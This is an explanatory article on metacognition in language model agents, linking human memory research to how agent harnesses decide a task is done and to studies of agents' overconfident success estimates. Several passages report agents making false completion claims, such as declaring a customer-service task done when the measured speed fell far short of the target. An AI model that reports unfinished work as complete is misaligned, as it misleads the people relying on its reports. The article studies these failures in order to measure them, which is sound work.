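# Metacognitive Monitoring and Control in Language Model Agents That Judge Their Own Progress

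## Monitoring, control and how an agent decides that it is finished

Metacognition is assessing and regulating one's own thinking. A student uses it when deciding to reread a chapter, as does a witness when declining to identify a face that seems only vaguely familiar. Psychologists divide it into monitoring, in which a system assesses its own work, and control, in which it uses that assessment to change what it does next.

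The same division applies to language model agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and reading the results. Agents repair software, handle customers' phone faults and run data analyses, sometimes for hours without a person watching. As it works, an agent needs to estimate how much remains, whether the task is finished and whether it can be finished at all. It then has to continue, check, ask for help or stop. The people responsible often learn how the job went from the agent's closing message. That message can wrongly report success because the agent's estimate was mistaken, or because the agent failed to act on a correct estimate or to pass it along.

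In this field, words such as "judge" and "know" refer to an output or internal state that varies with the agent's chance of success. Using these words does not settle whether the agent experiences anything.

### Two levels and two flows of information

Experimental work on metacognition began with memory. In 1965 the psychologist Josef T. Hart showed that people who cannot recall the answer to a general-knowledge question can still estimate, with some accuracy, whether they will recognize it later. This seemed paradoxical because it appeared to require people to inspect something they could not retrieve. Nelson and Narens (1990) addressed the puzzle in *Metamemory* and proposed a general framework, which researchers have since applied to language models.

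The framework splits cognition into an object level, which does the work (searching memory for a name, say), and a meta level, which keeps a running model of that work. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level's model, while control runs the other way and can start, continue or end an action. Nelson and Narens compared this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. The meta level has a model because, as Conant and Ashby had argued in 1970, a system needs one to steer a changing process toward a goal.

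Control by itself provides no information, so monitoring has to be a separate component, and in principle either can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens illustrate monitoring without control with a time traveller who sees everything but may not affect history. Psychologists have found such separations in people too. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a test for language models built on this independence. A system with control but no monitoring applies the same policy to all its answers, right or wrong. One with monitoring but no control also treats them all the same, even though it registers which are doubtful. The two conditions can therefore be hard to tell apart from the outside, because a model that stands by every answer may be ignoring a good assessment or may have none.

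Nelson and Narens also classified the judgments that monitoring produces. A judgment of learning is a prediction, made during or after study, of how well one will do on a later test of items one can currently recall. A feeling of knowing is a judgment that one knows an item one cannot currently recall, or will remember it on a later test. Confidence is a judgment about an answer one has already given. Judgments of learning and feelings of knowing correlate only loosely, so Nelson and Narens suspected that they reflect different aspects of memory.

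Both inform decisions about when to stop. In the framework, a learner sets a "norm of study", the degree of mastery that the coming test seems to require, and stops studying an item once the judgment of learning reaches that norm. This rule works well only if the judgment is accurate. Students whom Nelson and Leonesio told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it later recalled 49% of the items. A search of memory can end in two ways. If a candidate answer comes to mind and confidence in it passes a threshold, the person gives it. If nothing comes to mind, the person keeps searching as long as the feeling of knowing stays high enough and the expected reward justifies the effort, and then gives up. These thresholds can change even when knowledge doesn't. Marijuana, for instance, makes people more likely to give wrong answers without changing how many right ones they recall.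 Someone who stops early may therefore have misjudged the work or may have a low threshold for stopping.

The translation to language models is loose in places. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) treats a model's attempts at a problem as the object level, and its self-assessments, together with a learned rule for using them, as the meta level. It collects a "feeling of knowing" before the model attempts the problem, whereas people usually make that judgment after failing to recall something. The paper presents the mapping as operational, not as a literal model of human memory. Agents also differ from the original framework, in which the object level has no model of the meta level. An agent that writes "this is nearly done" reads that sentence again at the next step, so its assessment becomes part of its input.

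### The agent loop

*Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) relates the framework to the older feedback loop that Miller, Galanter and Pribram described in 1960. In this loop, a system compares the current state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. An agent's loop has the same outline, except that the model often makes the comparison itself.

The loop needs software to run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of state. The harness also determines when the run ends.

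Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and the history so far. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The harness executes the calls, adds the results to the history and calls the model again. In Anthropic's example, an agent is asked to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn it runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tool calls, so the harness ends the run. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is called the run's trajectory.

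In the framework, the edit is object-level work and the second test run supplies information for monitoring. With its last message, the agent both tells the user what happened and stops the loop. That overlap causes much of the difficulty in studying how agents stop.

### What ends a run

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue or stop. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates, and three compute the decision in their own code from structured state or a counter. The documentation for the remaining one did not make clear which method it uses. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so the count describes common practice but not precise market share. Most of these frameworks probably rely on the model because developers would otherwise have to write new code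 to recognize completion for each kind of task, whereas a model can declare any task finished.

The most explicit signal is a "done" call. The harness gives the model a tool for declaring the task complete and stops when the model uses it. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the loop in the institute's evaluation software runs until the model calls a tool named submit. Such a call is a completion claim, which is any statement or tool call by which the agent declares the task done. Unless the harness adds a check, the call ends the run whether or not the claim is true. Wang and colleagues describe a false completion, a completion claim made while the task is unfinished, in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. The task required a phone's data connection to reach at least 200 megabits per second, but the model called the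 done tool when the measured speed was 27.5, and the harness stopped.

Other harnesses stop when the model replies without calling a tool, as in Anthropic's example. Under this rule, any such reply counts as a decision to stop, even if the agent doesn't claim to be finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was given a research task with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it wrote that it had completed the first stage, ideation, and was ready for the next instruction. No instruction came, and the run ended with no experiment code written and a score of zero. The message was accurate about the stage reached, but it is unclear from the record whether the model thought its job was over or expected someone to answer. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the rule in a trial with eight models, where 45.5% of runs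 stalled because the agent replied with text when it needed to act. They also found that in the source code of OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which is defined there as having completed the task, even though the same list of statuses includes "stuck".

The harness can also prompt a model to continue after it stops. In UK AISI's software, a model that calls no tool receives a message urging it to continue if the submit tool is in use. Without that tool, the run ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a similar arrangement for the company's command-line coding agent. One signal marks the end of the loop, and a second appears only if the model declares the task complete. In unattended mode, if the model stops without that declaration, the harness inserts a message telling it that it is not done and that it should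 not declare the task complete while errors or steps remain. This instruction is sensible when the task can be finished, but on an impossible task it encourages over-persistence, which means continuing after the available evidence shows that further effort cannot succeed.

Prompting an agent to continue may get it to act again without making progress on its task. In an episode from *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate robots, a model repositioned the robot after being prompted to continue. It then judged further motion unwarranted and issued commands to hold still. The simulation kept running, but the task did not progress.

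With stage tags, the model ends its messages with a label for its current stage, which the harness reads to follow progress through the task. Some frameworks instead check only for a fixed phrase meaning that the task is done. Wang and colleagues used four tags on τ²-bench: gathering information, ready to act with nothing yet changed, something changed with work remaining, and complete. The reliability of the tags varies with the stage.

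A separate model can decide whether an agent has finished its work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal as a written condition. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the judge's reason as guidance. The other two verdicts clear the goal, so the loop can also end when a task is hopeless. The judge doesn't run commands or open files and relies only on what the working agent has brought into the conversation. If the agent never ran a test, the judge can't determine whether it would pass. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate.

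Finally, a harness can follow a rule that ignores the model's opinion. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes security exercises in which an agent hunts for a hidden string, the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, when the model's context window overflowed, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens. Wrong submissions carried no penalty and did not end the run, so an agent could not stop it by wrongly judging that it had finished. Checking the flag monitors the task from outside the agent, while the token limit controls the run without monitoring progress and ends it regardless of how close the agent is to success. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a check the working agent cannot write to should decide when the work is complete, and adds that someone then has to measure how often the check accepts unfinished work.

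Whether an agent stops too early depends partly on its harness. The same text-only reply ends the run in one system, triggers a reminder in another, and has no effect in a third, where only a correct flag counts.

### Three gaps

A run can end badly because of a fault in the agent's judgment, action or report. A monitoring gap occurs when the agent misjudges its progress. A control gap occurs when the agent judges its progress correctly but does not act accordingly. A reporting gap occurs when the agent's report to others does not match its trajectory or the state of the task.

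In an invented example, 100 runs have each reached a point where the task is unfinished and further work would help, so the right judgment is "unfinished" and the right action is to continue. Each run sends a status message at that point. The example also assumes that an observer can read the agent's judgment directly, which nobody can do in practice.

| Agent's judgment | Next action | Message | Runs | Gap |
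|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | Continues | "Still in progress" | 50 | None |
| Unfinished | Stops | "Incomplete" | 12 | Control |
| Unfinished | Stops | "Done" | 8 | Control and reporting |
| Finished | Stops | "Done" | 30 | Monitoring and reporting |

The agent judged 70 of the 100 runs correctly, and the other 30 have a monitoring gap. It acted correctly on 50 of the 70 it judged correctly, and the other 20 have a control gap. It reported 62 runs correctly (the 50 it continued and the 12 it stopped with an honest message), and the other 38 have a reporting gap.

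Outcomes alone show that the agent abandoned 50 runs early, but not that it misjudged 30 of them and failed to act on a correct judgment in the other 20. These two failures need different repairs. If the agent judged every run correctly but still acted on only five-sevenths of its correct judgments, about 71 of the 100 runs would continue. If its judgment stayed the same but it always acted on it, 70 would. The improvements are nearly equal, but the first requires better evidence about the state of the task, such as a test the agent has to run, while the second requires a rule for what the agent does once it has the evidence.

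All 38 claims of completion were false, but the messages alone don't show which ones matched the agent's own judgment. The agent had judged the task complete in 30 cases and incomplete in the other eight. Better monitoring would correct the 30 but not the eight, where the agent's judgment was already right. A harness that treats any text reply as completion would log the 12 honest stops as finished, whatever the text said.

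An agent can also go wrong after it has finished the task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a system for classifying agent failures, lists premature termination, in which the agent stops before the required end conditions hold, and "termination miss", in which it keeps acting after producing its final answer. The definition of termination miss attributes the error to a failure to recognize completion. The trajectory alone cannot establish this, because an agent that recognized completion but failed to stop would leave the same record.

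### Why a stated judgment is only evidence

Researchers cannot directly observe what the first column of the table lists, so they ask the agent for its judgment or infer it from what the agent writes and does. A stated judgment is evidence of monitoring, not the monitoring itself.

Nelson and Narens made the same point about people by comparing introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took the view through the telescope as a true picture of the sky, while a student of optics studies what the instrument transmits faithfully and what it distorts. They proposed to study introspective reports as the student of optics studies the telescope, treating them as data that need explaining and comparing them with performance. One of their examples shows how a report can mislead even when the underlying assessment is sound. A person who recalls two plausible answers and feels strongly about both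 may give only one, with low confidence because the other may be right. If told that the first answer was wrong, the person may then report a strong feeling of knowing, since the remaining answer must be correct.

Agents' statements about their progress can also be misleading. A model may omit a status tag because it went straight to the next tool call, or write "done" because the format seemed to require a closing line. Wang and colleagues found that reports can change with the surrounding conditions even when actual progress does not, and they decline to infer what a model represents internally. Monitoring may therefore have worked even when a statement is wrong or missing, and a correct statement may not come from monitoring at all. For example, an agent that always answers "unfinished" would be right on all 100 of the invented runs.

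An agent's actions are a second source of evidence about how it judges its progress, but they can be ambiguous. An agent that goes back to test a doubtful step behaves as if it judged the work unfinished. An agent that stops may have judged the work complete, or it may have a low threshold for stopping, like the people in the memory experiments.

### Measuring confidence

Many studies use verbal confidence, a probability or rating of success that the model states in words or numbers. It can be compared with outcomes in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so about 70% of runs given a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. Nelson and Narens called these absolute and relative accuracy, and noted that relative accuracy can be perfect even when judgments are overconfident throughout.

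Overconfidence, in its simplest measure, is average confidence minus the overall success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) first groups the runs by stated confidence. In each group it takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the success rate, and it then averages these differences, weighting each group by its share of the runs:

ECE = Σ (runs in group ÷ all runs) × |average confidence − success rate|

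A score of zero is perfect. The differences are absolute, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another, as it can in the simpler measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Nelson and Narens preferred the related Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which leaves out ties. When there are no ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

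Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It states 0.9 confidence on five and succeeds at three of them. On the other five it states 0.7 and succeeds at one. The actual success rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so ECE is half of 0.3 plus half of 0.5, or 0.40. AUROC compares each of the four successes with each of the six failures, for 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71.

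Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence, so 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.2. The last column of the table shows a different agent that states 0.4 on every task and succeeds at the same four tasks.

| Measure | As stated | After recalibration | Always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
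| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Recalibration removes all the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because the runs stay in the same order. The agent that always states 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which runs to check.

The distinction also matters for control. A harness might make the agent abstain (decline to act) whenever its confidence falls below 0.5. With the agent's original confidences, the rule never applies, and the agent fails six of the ten tasks. After recalibration, the rule blocks the five low-confidence tasks, which prevents four failures but also one success. The other two failures still occur, and no threshold could block them without also blocking the three successes that received the same confidence. The example overstates the benefit of recalibration because it fits and tests the correction on the same ten tasks. In practice,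 recalibration needs a record of outcomes on similar tasks, which can be slow and expensive to collect when agent runs are long.

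## Human studies of judgments that fail to guide action

When people answer from memory, they seem to withhold answers that fall below some level of confidence, as an agent does when its harness makes it abstain below a set level. A witness who half-remembers a name can offer it or say "I don't remember", depending on how likely the name seems to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Psychologists record the answer, the person's confidence in it and the decision to give or withhold it separately, so that they can distinguish a bad judgment from a good one that the person ignored.

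### Choosing which answers to volunteer

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) distinguish how much people report from how accurate the report is. Suppose five people attended an event and a witness correctly names three of them. The witness has reported 60% of the names with perfect accuracy. Naming a fourth person who wasn't there leaves the 60% unchanged but lowers accuracy to 75%. Withholding doubtful answers can therefore make a report more accurate, at the risk of losing some correct ones.

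In their model, a person gives an answer when its estimated probability of being correct reaches a threshold. Rewards and penalties set this threshold, which Nelson and Narens described. A poor report can come from bad memory, estimates that don't separate right answers from wrong ones, decisions that disregard the estimates, or a badly placed threshold.

In the first experiment, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions. They had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost one shekel for some students and ten for others. For a student whose confidence p is well calibrated, answering earns on average p − (1 − p) shekels with the smaller penalty and p − 10(1 − p) with the larger one. The break-even points are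 0.50 and about 0.91, so a student who is 70% sure should answer under the smaller penalty and skip the question under the larger one.

The students' decisions followed their confidence closely. A single confidence threshold for each student reproduced 92% of the choices, and the estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 on the mild terms and 0.84 on the harsh ones. Among students who wrote their own answers rather than picking from a list, 47% of answers were correct when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were correct on the mild terms and 88% on the harsh ones. They also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. Gamma, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 between confidence and volunteering an answer but 0.87 between confidence and correctness.

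In a second experiment, with 30 students and only the mild terms, Koriat and Goldsmith tested what happens when confidence poorly predicts accuracy. They mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with "Sydney".

| Measure | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
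| Gamma, confidence and volunteering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold for volunteering | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Correct when required to answer | 28% | 12% |
| Correct among volunteered answers | 75% | 21% |

The students applied much the same rule to both kinds of question, but on the deceptive ones it lost them money. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because on a set of ordinary but very hard questions that Koriat and Goldsmith also assembled, accuracy rose from 11% when students had to answer to 63% when they could skip. The deceptive questions produced a monitoring gap, while control worked as usual. Confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a stricter threshold would have helped little, though someone who saw only the wrong answers might have blamed recklessness and recommended one.

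Measuring people's confidence may change what they do. In the second experiment, students who took the forced test first, with its confidence ratings, later used an average threshold of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for those who began with the free test. The forced answering could have caused this difference as easily as the ratings. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* isolates the effect of the rating and finds that people who rate how well they have learned material choose to restudy more of it. Researchers who ask an agent for its confidence before each step may likewise change what it does.

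### Testing whether judgments cause choices

Confidence and choice could be correlated without one causing the other. A hard question might lower confidence and, separately, make a person hesitate. In *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice* (2008), Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn tested whether judgments affect choices by changing people's judgments of their learning while keeping their actual learning equal.

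Participants studied word pairs over two trials. Some pairs appeared three times on the first trial and once on the second, and others appeared once and then three times. By the end, people recalled both sets equally well, yet they gave lower judgments of learning to the pairs they had seen only once on the first trial. They also chose those pairs more often for further study, so their choices followed their mistaken judgments rather than their actual memory. When people judged their learning after a delay, the bias disappeared from both their judgments and their choices. Delayed judgments generally predict later memory better than immediate ones, according to *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on older adults.

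Metcalfe and Finn's last experiment used word pairs that people remember much better in one direction than in the other. People judged both directions similarly, so they were overconfident about the harder one, and their study choices reflected this. Together, the experiments make it likely that the judgments affect study choices, but they don't rule out every alternative. For example, a lingering impression of which pairs were hard at first could have affected judgments and choices separately.

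Judgments can influence choices without determining them. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* points out that a choice usually commits a person to something, whereas a judgment may have no consequences. A learner may rate 40 of 60 items as poorly learned but not want to restudy all 40, because restudying takes effort or because the learner underestimates its benefit. Calling this a control gap requires knowing what the extra study was worth to the learner. The same caution applies to an agent that states low confidence in its code but submits it anyway when another round of testing would take a lot of resources.

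### Accurate confidence that does not guide action

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often recognize that a ritual such as repeated hand washing is excessive but cannot stop. Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, tested whether a similar gap between judgment and action appears in a simple learning task. They compared 24 patients with 25 people without OCD, matched for age, gender and estimated verbal IQ.

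On each of 300 trials, participants placed a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch a particle that would fly out from the center. Before seeing where it landed, they rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of catching it. The landing points scattered around a hidden average position, which had a one-in-eight chance of jumping on each trial. A good player moves the bucket a long way after a jump, then gives each landing less weight as more accumulate around the new position. Vaghi and colleagues measured this with a learning rate, the distance a participant moved the bucket divided by the size of the last miss. Someone who missed by 20 degrees and moved the bucket 10 degrees toward the landing point had a learning rate of 0.5.

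The patients' average learning rate was 0.52, against 0.31 for the comparison group. They moved the bucket toward the latest particle even when earlier trials gave good reason to treat its position as random scatter. But their confidence fell after a jump and recovered as evidence accumulated, and Vaghi and colleagues could not distinguish this pattern from that of the other participants. In a regression predicting changes in bucket position from changes in confidence, the average coefficient was 0.05 for patients and 0.12 for the others. The link was weaker in patients with more severe symptoms (r = −0.43).

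This looks like a control gap, but the evidence for intact monitoring is limited. Vaghi and colleagues standardized each person's ratings, so they compared how confidence rose and fell, not whether its level was right. Their statistical models also explained over 80% of the variation in bucket movements for a typical participant but only 11 to 15% of the variation in confidence, so they may have missed differences in confidence. And because participants were supposed to rate their own bucket placement, a patient who placed the bucket poorly should have been less confident of a catch, however well the patient understood where particles tended to land. Vaghi and colleagues accept that the patients' confidence did not track their actions. The patients may have understood the task well but misjudged their own performance.

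Later attempts to find the weaker link have had mixed results. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* gave the same task to 437 people online to test whether the separation follows compulsivity in particular or other psychiatric symptoms as well. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* did not find the weaker link in its own experiment. It notes that researchers have reported the weaker link both in patients and in compulsive people generally, but cites two small patient studies that also failed to find it. Its possible explanations include differences between the tasks and too few participants to detect the effect. Results from the general population also may not carry over to patients. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive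 individuals* (Hoven, Rouault and colleagues, 2023) notes that patients have tended to show lower confidence than healthy people, while in general samples compulsive symptoms go with higher confidence or have no relation to it.

*Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* describes two patients who based their restudy time on their judgments of learning, as healthy people did, although those judgments poorly predicted what they would recall. Two other patients judged their learning accurately but did not allocate their time accordingly. Monitoring and control can therefore fail separately, though four cases cannot show how common either failure is. The second two patients may not have had a control failure at all. They spent more time on the items they judged easier, as healthy learners do when they are short of time, so their judgments may have guided them toward an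 unusual goal.

### Effort as a source of confidence

Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argue that action can also come before judgment. They compare the problem to William James's question of whether people run from a bear because they are afraid or are afraid because they run. A learner may study a word pair for longer because it seems hard, or may find out that it is hard by having to study it longer.

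An unpublished experiment that Koriat ran in 1983 gave reason to doubt that learners' judgments guide their study time. Learners spent more time on pairs that other people had rated as difficult (the correlation between rated ease and study time was −0.82). If they were studying each pair until they had mastered it, the extra time should have reduced the differences in recall between easy and hard pairs. It did not, and the learners knew this, since their judgments after studying still correlated with the ease ratings at 0.95. Study time seemed mostly to reflect how difficult the pairs were.

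Koriat and colleagues propose that both directions operate and predict a different pattern for each. More study time should go with higher confidence when a learner spends it on a pair because of a higher reward, but with lower confidence when the pair simply takes longer to learn. In self-paced study without special rewards, the second pattern would make long study time a useful warning that an item may be forgotten, provided that slowly learned items are harder to remember. *Easy Comes, Easy Goes?* (Koriat, 2008) cites the 2006 experiments as evidence that they are. In *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014) tested whether learners' interpretation of differences in study time shapes their judgments by inducing them to interpret those differences in one way or the other.

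An agent's trajectory contains similar evidence of effort. From a record of forty tool calls on one bug, a model could conclude either that most of the work is done or that the bug is beyond its ability. When low confidence accompanies long runs, the doubt may be a cause or a result of the extra work, so studies of agents need to record when each confidence statement was made.

### Whether the framework fits language models

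In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) argue for applying these ideas to generative AI. Researchers study calibration, the decision to search for more evidence, tool use and self-correction under separate names, but Ji and colleagues regard them as parts of a single problem, which is how a system manages its own output. They define "metacognition" as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and explicitly exclude conscious introspection.

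Ji and colleagues describe the process as a chain in which the system produces some intermediate material, interprets it as a signal about the state of its work, selects an action in response, and may save the result for later steps. An agent that fixes code might run a test, read the failure as a sign that the job is unfinished, edit the file again, and record what it tried. On this account, a confidence score that nothing later uses is only a diagnostic reading. The chain also includes the setting in which people receive the signal, since users may overlook an accurate warning or trust a bad one. Their position paper offers a way to organize research but does not test whether the framework predicts behavior better than a simpler description.

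The chain helps locate a fault, but it covers more than the model, because Ji and colleagues allow monitoring to take place in a separate verifier, a memory store or the harness. If an outside test program detects an error and forces a retry, the combined system has monitored and controlled its work, but the model itself may not have assessed anything. Anyone making a claim about metacognition therefore has to specify whether it concerns the model alone or the model together with its harness.

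One objection to the comparison is that a language model may have no separate meta level, because the same network writes both the code and the sentence about whether the code works. Proust reviews a related dispute among psychologists about people and animals. One camp holds that monitoring requires representing one's own uncertainty as uncertainty. The other holds that feelings of ease or error can guide behavior without any thought about one's own mind, and it credits infants and some animals with metacognition. Toddlers aged 20 months, for instance, selectively ask for help when they can't remember where a toy is. On the second view, a distinct information flow is enough for metacognition, and Nelson and Narens's two levels need not be two separate parts.

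Researchers still have to show that such a flow exists. In early experiments, animals could decline difficult trials, and many did so at sensible moments. Computer simulations then showed that an animal could produce the same behavior by learning which responses had earned rewards or by avoiding stimuli that had led to penalties. Researchers responded with tests that separate the main task from the response that regulates it, and Proust reports a stronger consensus that many animals do monitor their performance. A language model might likewise decline a task because training penalized failures on similar-looking tasks. This could be useful, but it would reflect the type of task rather than the model's own attempt.

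Having the model attempt one task repeatedly would help separate the two explanations. If its confidence is higher after the successful attempts than after the failed ones, the task's difficulty cannot explain the difference. Comparing the model's rating with that of another model that reads the same trajectory would then show whether the first model has information that an outside reader lacks. Measuring the model's internal activations can address the same question more directly.

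Another objection is that a model's descriptions of itself may be learned text. Human writing is full of phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and "that should fix it", and a model can produce them where they usually occur without assessing anything. Similarly, psychologists have argued since the 1960s and 1970s that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do and explain their behavior with ready-made theories. People's confidence can also rest on stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, or on how consistently an answer comes to mind. Proust notes that this consistency can predict what other people will answer even when everyone is wrong. The objection makes any single statement weaker evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't rule monitoring out, because a learned phrase can still carry information if the model uses it more often when it has succeeded.

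A harder problem is that a purely functional definition of metacognition may be too broad. Critics of the broad view ask why keeping one's balance wouldn't qualify, since it also involves monitoring and correction. Defenders reply that metacognition concerns the quality of information, such as whether a memory is right, and that it involves conscious feelings. Researchers who set consciousness aside for language models can use only the point about information quality, which excludes a thermostat but may still include a simple program that checks its own calculations.

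A researcher who uses the terms functionally is therefore making claims about information and causes. An agent monitors its work if it has an output or internal state that varies with how well the work is going. That monitoring guides control if changing the output or state, while leaving the work unchanged, would change what the agent does next. Identifying a control gap also requires a standard for the right action, because the same confidence can justify different actions. Under one set of Koriat and Goldsmith's payoffs, 70% confidence justifies answering, while under another it justifies staying silent. None of this implies that the agent has a separate module for self-assessment, or that it fails as often as patients or students do.

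## Studies that ask agents how likely they are to succeed

Researchers can test whether a language model monitors its work by asking for its probability of success and comparing that with the outcome. Early experiments did this with single questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had each model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true. They also trained an extra output on each model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. For the training data, they had the model answer each question 30 times and recorded which answers were correct.

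After the largest model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions it had not seen. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.69 for writing Python functions, and the probabilities were often too low. Some of this skill could come from recognizing questions that are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average prediction was about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right. The predictions therefore depended a little on the particular model, and probably much more on the questions.

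An agent's success depends on a long series of actions, so it may be harder to predict. Most studies of agents also ask the agent to state its confidence instead of training a separate output, so the 2022 results don't carry over directly.

### Estimates before, during and after a software repair

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software and tests check whether the changes work. The tasks average 107 changed lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them.

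For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it read the trajectory up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a further condition, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

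| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

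Every average in the table is far above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Predicting each model's actual success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, where lower is better. The best scores Kaddour and colleagues obtained with any of the three prompts in the table were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The success rate is not known in advance, but using an estimate from a modest number of past runs would have predicted these outcomes better than the assessors did.

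The evidence on discrimination is weaker because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task about a browser's dark mode, the first assessor gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. The reviewer found the logic of the finished patch sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could be due to chance.

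The agents' estimates fell as they worked. Between the 25% and 75% points of a run, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. This brought GPT's average closer to its true success rate, but it did not help identify the failing runs, because confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and unsuccessful ones. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 points on runs that failed. AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Claude's average then jumped from 17% at the 75% point to 61% for the finished patch, so the estimates may have depended more on how complete the work looked than on how good it was.

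### What the bug-finding prompt changes

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by up to 15 points. Because the estimates are so inflated, lowering them all by the same amount improves calibration but, like recalibration, leaves the ranking unchanged. To improve discrimination, the prompt has to lower estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones.

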